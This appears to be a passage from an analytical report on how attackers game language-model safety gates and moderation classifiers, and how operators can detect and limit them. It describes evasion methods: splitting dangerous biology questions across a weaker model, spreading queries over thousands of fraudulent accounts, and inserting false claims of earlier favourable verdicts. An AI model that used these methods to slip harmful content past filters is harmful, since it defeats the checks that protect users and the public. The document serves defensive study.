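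Flagging even 6% of honest series is a lot when attacks are rare. If attackers send 100 of every 100,000 series of queries, a detector that catches all 100 also flags about 6,000 honest series, so only about one flagged series in 60 is an attack. An operator could reasonably slow the flagged accounts down or ask for more information, but not close them.

Attackers can also need far fewer queries to get past a text gate. An attacker who sees only an image classifier's verdict may need tens of thousands of similar queries. Li and colleagues allowed their automated attacker eight queries per item, which was enough to get 6 or 7 of 50 phishing emails past Jev and 13 to 20 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra. An honest user who keeps rewording a refused question might also send eight queries.

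An adversary can avoid sending similar queries by splitting a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless, much as a thief splits a large payment into small ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 hard multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. When a weaker model split up the questions and combined the answers, the figure rose to about 50%. The weaker model did little better than chance on its own.

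Brown and colleagues then tried something like a bank's running total. For each user, the defender keeps the 30 most suspicious queries so far, and a model judges them together. They measured how often a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. One large open model scored 71% when judging single queries and 86% when judging users. A smaller model they had trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%.

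Keeping the most suspicious queries works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push old queries out of a fixed window by sending harmless ones. But the harmless queries still raised false alarms considerably.

### One person with many accounts

These detectors work best when the defender can tell which queries come from the same person, which can be hard. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on answers from its Claude models. They made over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' queries with those of unrelated customers.

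Anthropic caught the largest campaign, with 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. In another campaign, shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped link the accounts. These companies needed millions of queries because they wanted to copy a model. Someone who needs only eight queries to get something past a filter leaves far fewer clues.

According to a joint 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, such campaigns also spread their queries over several providers so that no single provider notices. The US agencies advise model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see.

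The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected accounts. This makes the answers less useful to an adversary, but customers suspected by mistake also get worse ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that persistent attackers continuously test the company's safeguards. Anthropic stopped the activity in each case the report describes and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. But it chose those cases because they were notable, so they can't show how many such tests it missed.

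### How long a model stays the same

An update to a gate can interrupt a search or make its results useless. Some gates change often. Jev, for example, came out in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Li and colleagues tested version 1.13, the latest at the time, and TypeSafe AI has since released 1.14.

Other models stay the same for years. OpenAI will retire the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini in January 2027, two and a half years after its release. (The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it gave three for this one.)

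OpenAI also offers a dedicated moderation model, which it plans to upgrade continuously, and warns that customers who set their own cutoffs may need to recalibrate them. The version named in OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* dates from September 2024, so if it is still in use, it has gone more than two years without an upgrade.

Even frequent updates are slow compared with a short search. The whole series of attacks on Jev took about 200 seconds, so it would fit between two of Proofpoint's five-minute updates.

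An update also has to remove the weakness the adversary found. Li and colleagues' strongest attack for harmful requests got 15% of them past GLM-5.1, 28% past GLM-5.2 and 25% past GLM-5.3. The samples are small, so the oldest version may not be the most robust, but there is no sign that the newer versions are harder to attack. An operator who relies on updates should rerun known attacks on each new version.

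### Auditing what the gate trusts

Many gates, including the one Bachar and colleagues tested, are designed to accept high-confidence answers without further checks. An operator can still review a random sample of those answers.

Random checks of confident passes, like random review of a queue, catch people who repeatedly submit harmful items. But if the operator checks 1% of them, someone who gets a single harmful item through has a 99% chance of escaping notice.

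An audit also comes after the item has passed, and sometimes even the gate acts too late. OpenAI can return moderation scores along with a chatbot's answer. But if the developer streams the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes, the scores arrive only when the answer is complete, and the user may already have read it.

### What makes language model gates easier to game

A spam filter like naive Bayes only weighs the words in an email, so it can't follow instructions written there. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the sender's text through the same channel, so it could follow instructions from either. Crude attempts to exploit this mostly fail now. In Li and colleagues' tests, telling a model to ignore its question didn't get any harmful requests past any of the six models.

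False information worked better, at least on phishing. Text that falsely reported a favourable verdict from an earlier check got up to 29% of phishing emails past Jev, compared with only 3% to 5% for claims of authority without a verdict. The greater danger seems to be that the model counts the sender's claims as evidence, rather than that it obeys the sender. Li and colleagues advise developers not to let fields that an attacker can write reach Jev as trusted information.

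Many customers also share the same hosted model. OpenAI's moderation model is free to use, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a post on the company's developer forum, names Grammarly and ElevenLabs as users. Wording that scores low for one customer will score low for the others, just as good words for Hotmail's shared filter worked on all its users. An adversary can also test wording through their own account with the provider, so a customer who watches for repeated queries would see only the finished attack.

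Some vendors publish suggested cutoffs, as TypeSafe AI does for Jev. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* suggests sending everything that scores between 0.15 and 0.85 to human review, and Cleanlab lists 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as typical. Others keep theirs secret. OpenAI doesn't reveal the scores at which its moderation model flags content, as a user points out in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on the company's forum.

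Publishing a cutoff probably weakens security only slightly, since attackers could usually find it with a short search anyway. The larger risk is that customers copy a number that doesn't suit them. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* warns that a cutoff for one policy doesn't transfer safely to another, and advises customers to watch the scores of real traffic before they block anything.

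Perhaps the most serious difference is that customers often can't retrain a language model. When Lowd and Meek retrained their spam filters on padded spam, the filters recovered almost completely against the same padding. OpenAI used to let customers train its models on their own examples, but it closed this service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

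A customer who discovers that adversaries are using a new trick can rewrite the instructions, move the cutoffs, add another filter or retrain a small second model, like the one Bachar and colleagues built to predict mistakes. But the weakness in the main model remains until the provider fixes it, though customers who run open-weight models on their own computers can retrain them.

### What makes them harder to game

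A language model can read material beyond the message itself, such as the earlier conversation or details of the sender's account. This helps most when the adversary can't write that material. Faking an account's age costs money, but a linked web page may be more text from the same adversary.

A language model can also give reasons that people or software can check. If it clears an email because the link leads to the bank's own website, a simple program can compare the link's address with the bank's. An unchecked reason is much less useful, because asking a model to reason can merely inflate its confidence, as it did in the tests by Bachar and colleagues.

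Decision models don't give reasons. *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) attributes the speed of Jev, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API to skipping the written answer. An operator who wants reasons has to ask a slower model, which is practical for doubtful cases but not for every message.

The third advantage is that many users have accounts. Spam comes from strangers, but a chatbot's operator may have a user's payment details and a history of earlier requests. OpenAI suggests that developers take action on accounts that submit flagged content. The advantage is smaller when a company offers its own users a model hosted by another provider. The company knows who sent each message but can't see tests an attacker ran elsewhere. The provider can see those tests but may not know which of the company's users sent the final message.

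### Bulk harm and single failures

A filter that blocks 99% of a million spam messages still lets through 10,000, but each of those does little harm. If a filter is meant to keep a chatbot from helping someone build a biological weapon, a single failure could be a disaster.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

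1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Allowing an adversary a tenth as many attempts protects about as well as making the filter miss a tenth as often. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an adversary who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after ten refusals cuts that chance to 10%, but an adversary with ten accounts can still make 100 attempts.

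Real attempts aren't independent. Resending the same message adds little to the chance of getting through if the gate nearly always returns the same result, but an adversary who learns from each refusal will do better than the figures in the table.

It is also hard to show that a gate is reliable enough. To keep an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts below 1%, the chance per attempt has to stay below about 0.01%. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tests with no failures.

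Li and colleagues used 100 items per condition. Jev had caught 79 harmful requests, and several of their attacks failed to get any of these past it. They report a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0 for these success rates, which is misleading because their method resamples the observed results and can't produce a success if the sample contains none. A standard calculation allows a true rate of up to 3.7%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

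The cost rule for setting cutoffs has the same problem. If a miss costs 10 million and a review costs 5, the operator should review anything with more than a 0.00005% probability of harm. Nobody can calibrate a model that finely. For the few topics where one failure would be a disaster, it may be better to review or refuse every request and accept the false positives.

Adding a second gate can help too. Two independent gates that each let through 1% of attacks would together let through 0.01%. They have to fail on different items, though, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that some do. The sentence that made Llama Guard 3 miss most of the phishing it had caught had no effect on Jev. In a separate test on hidden instructions, it raised the share of attacks flagged by Prompt Guard 2, another of Meta's classifiers, from 66% to 100%.
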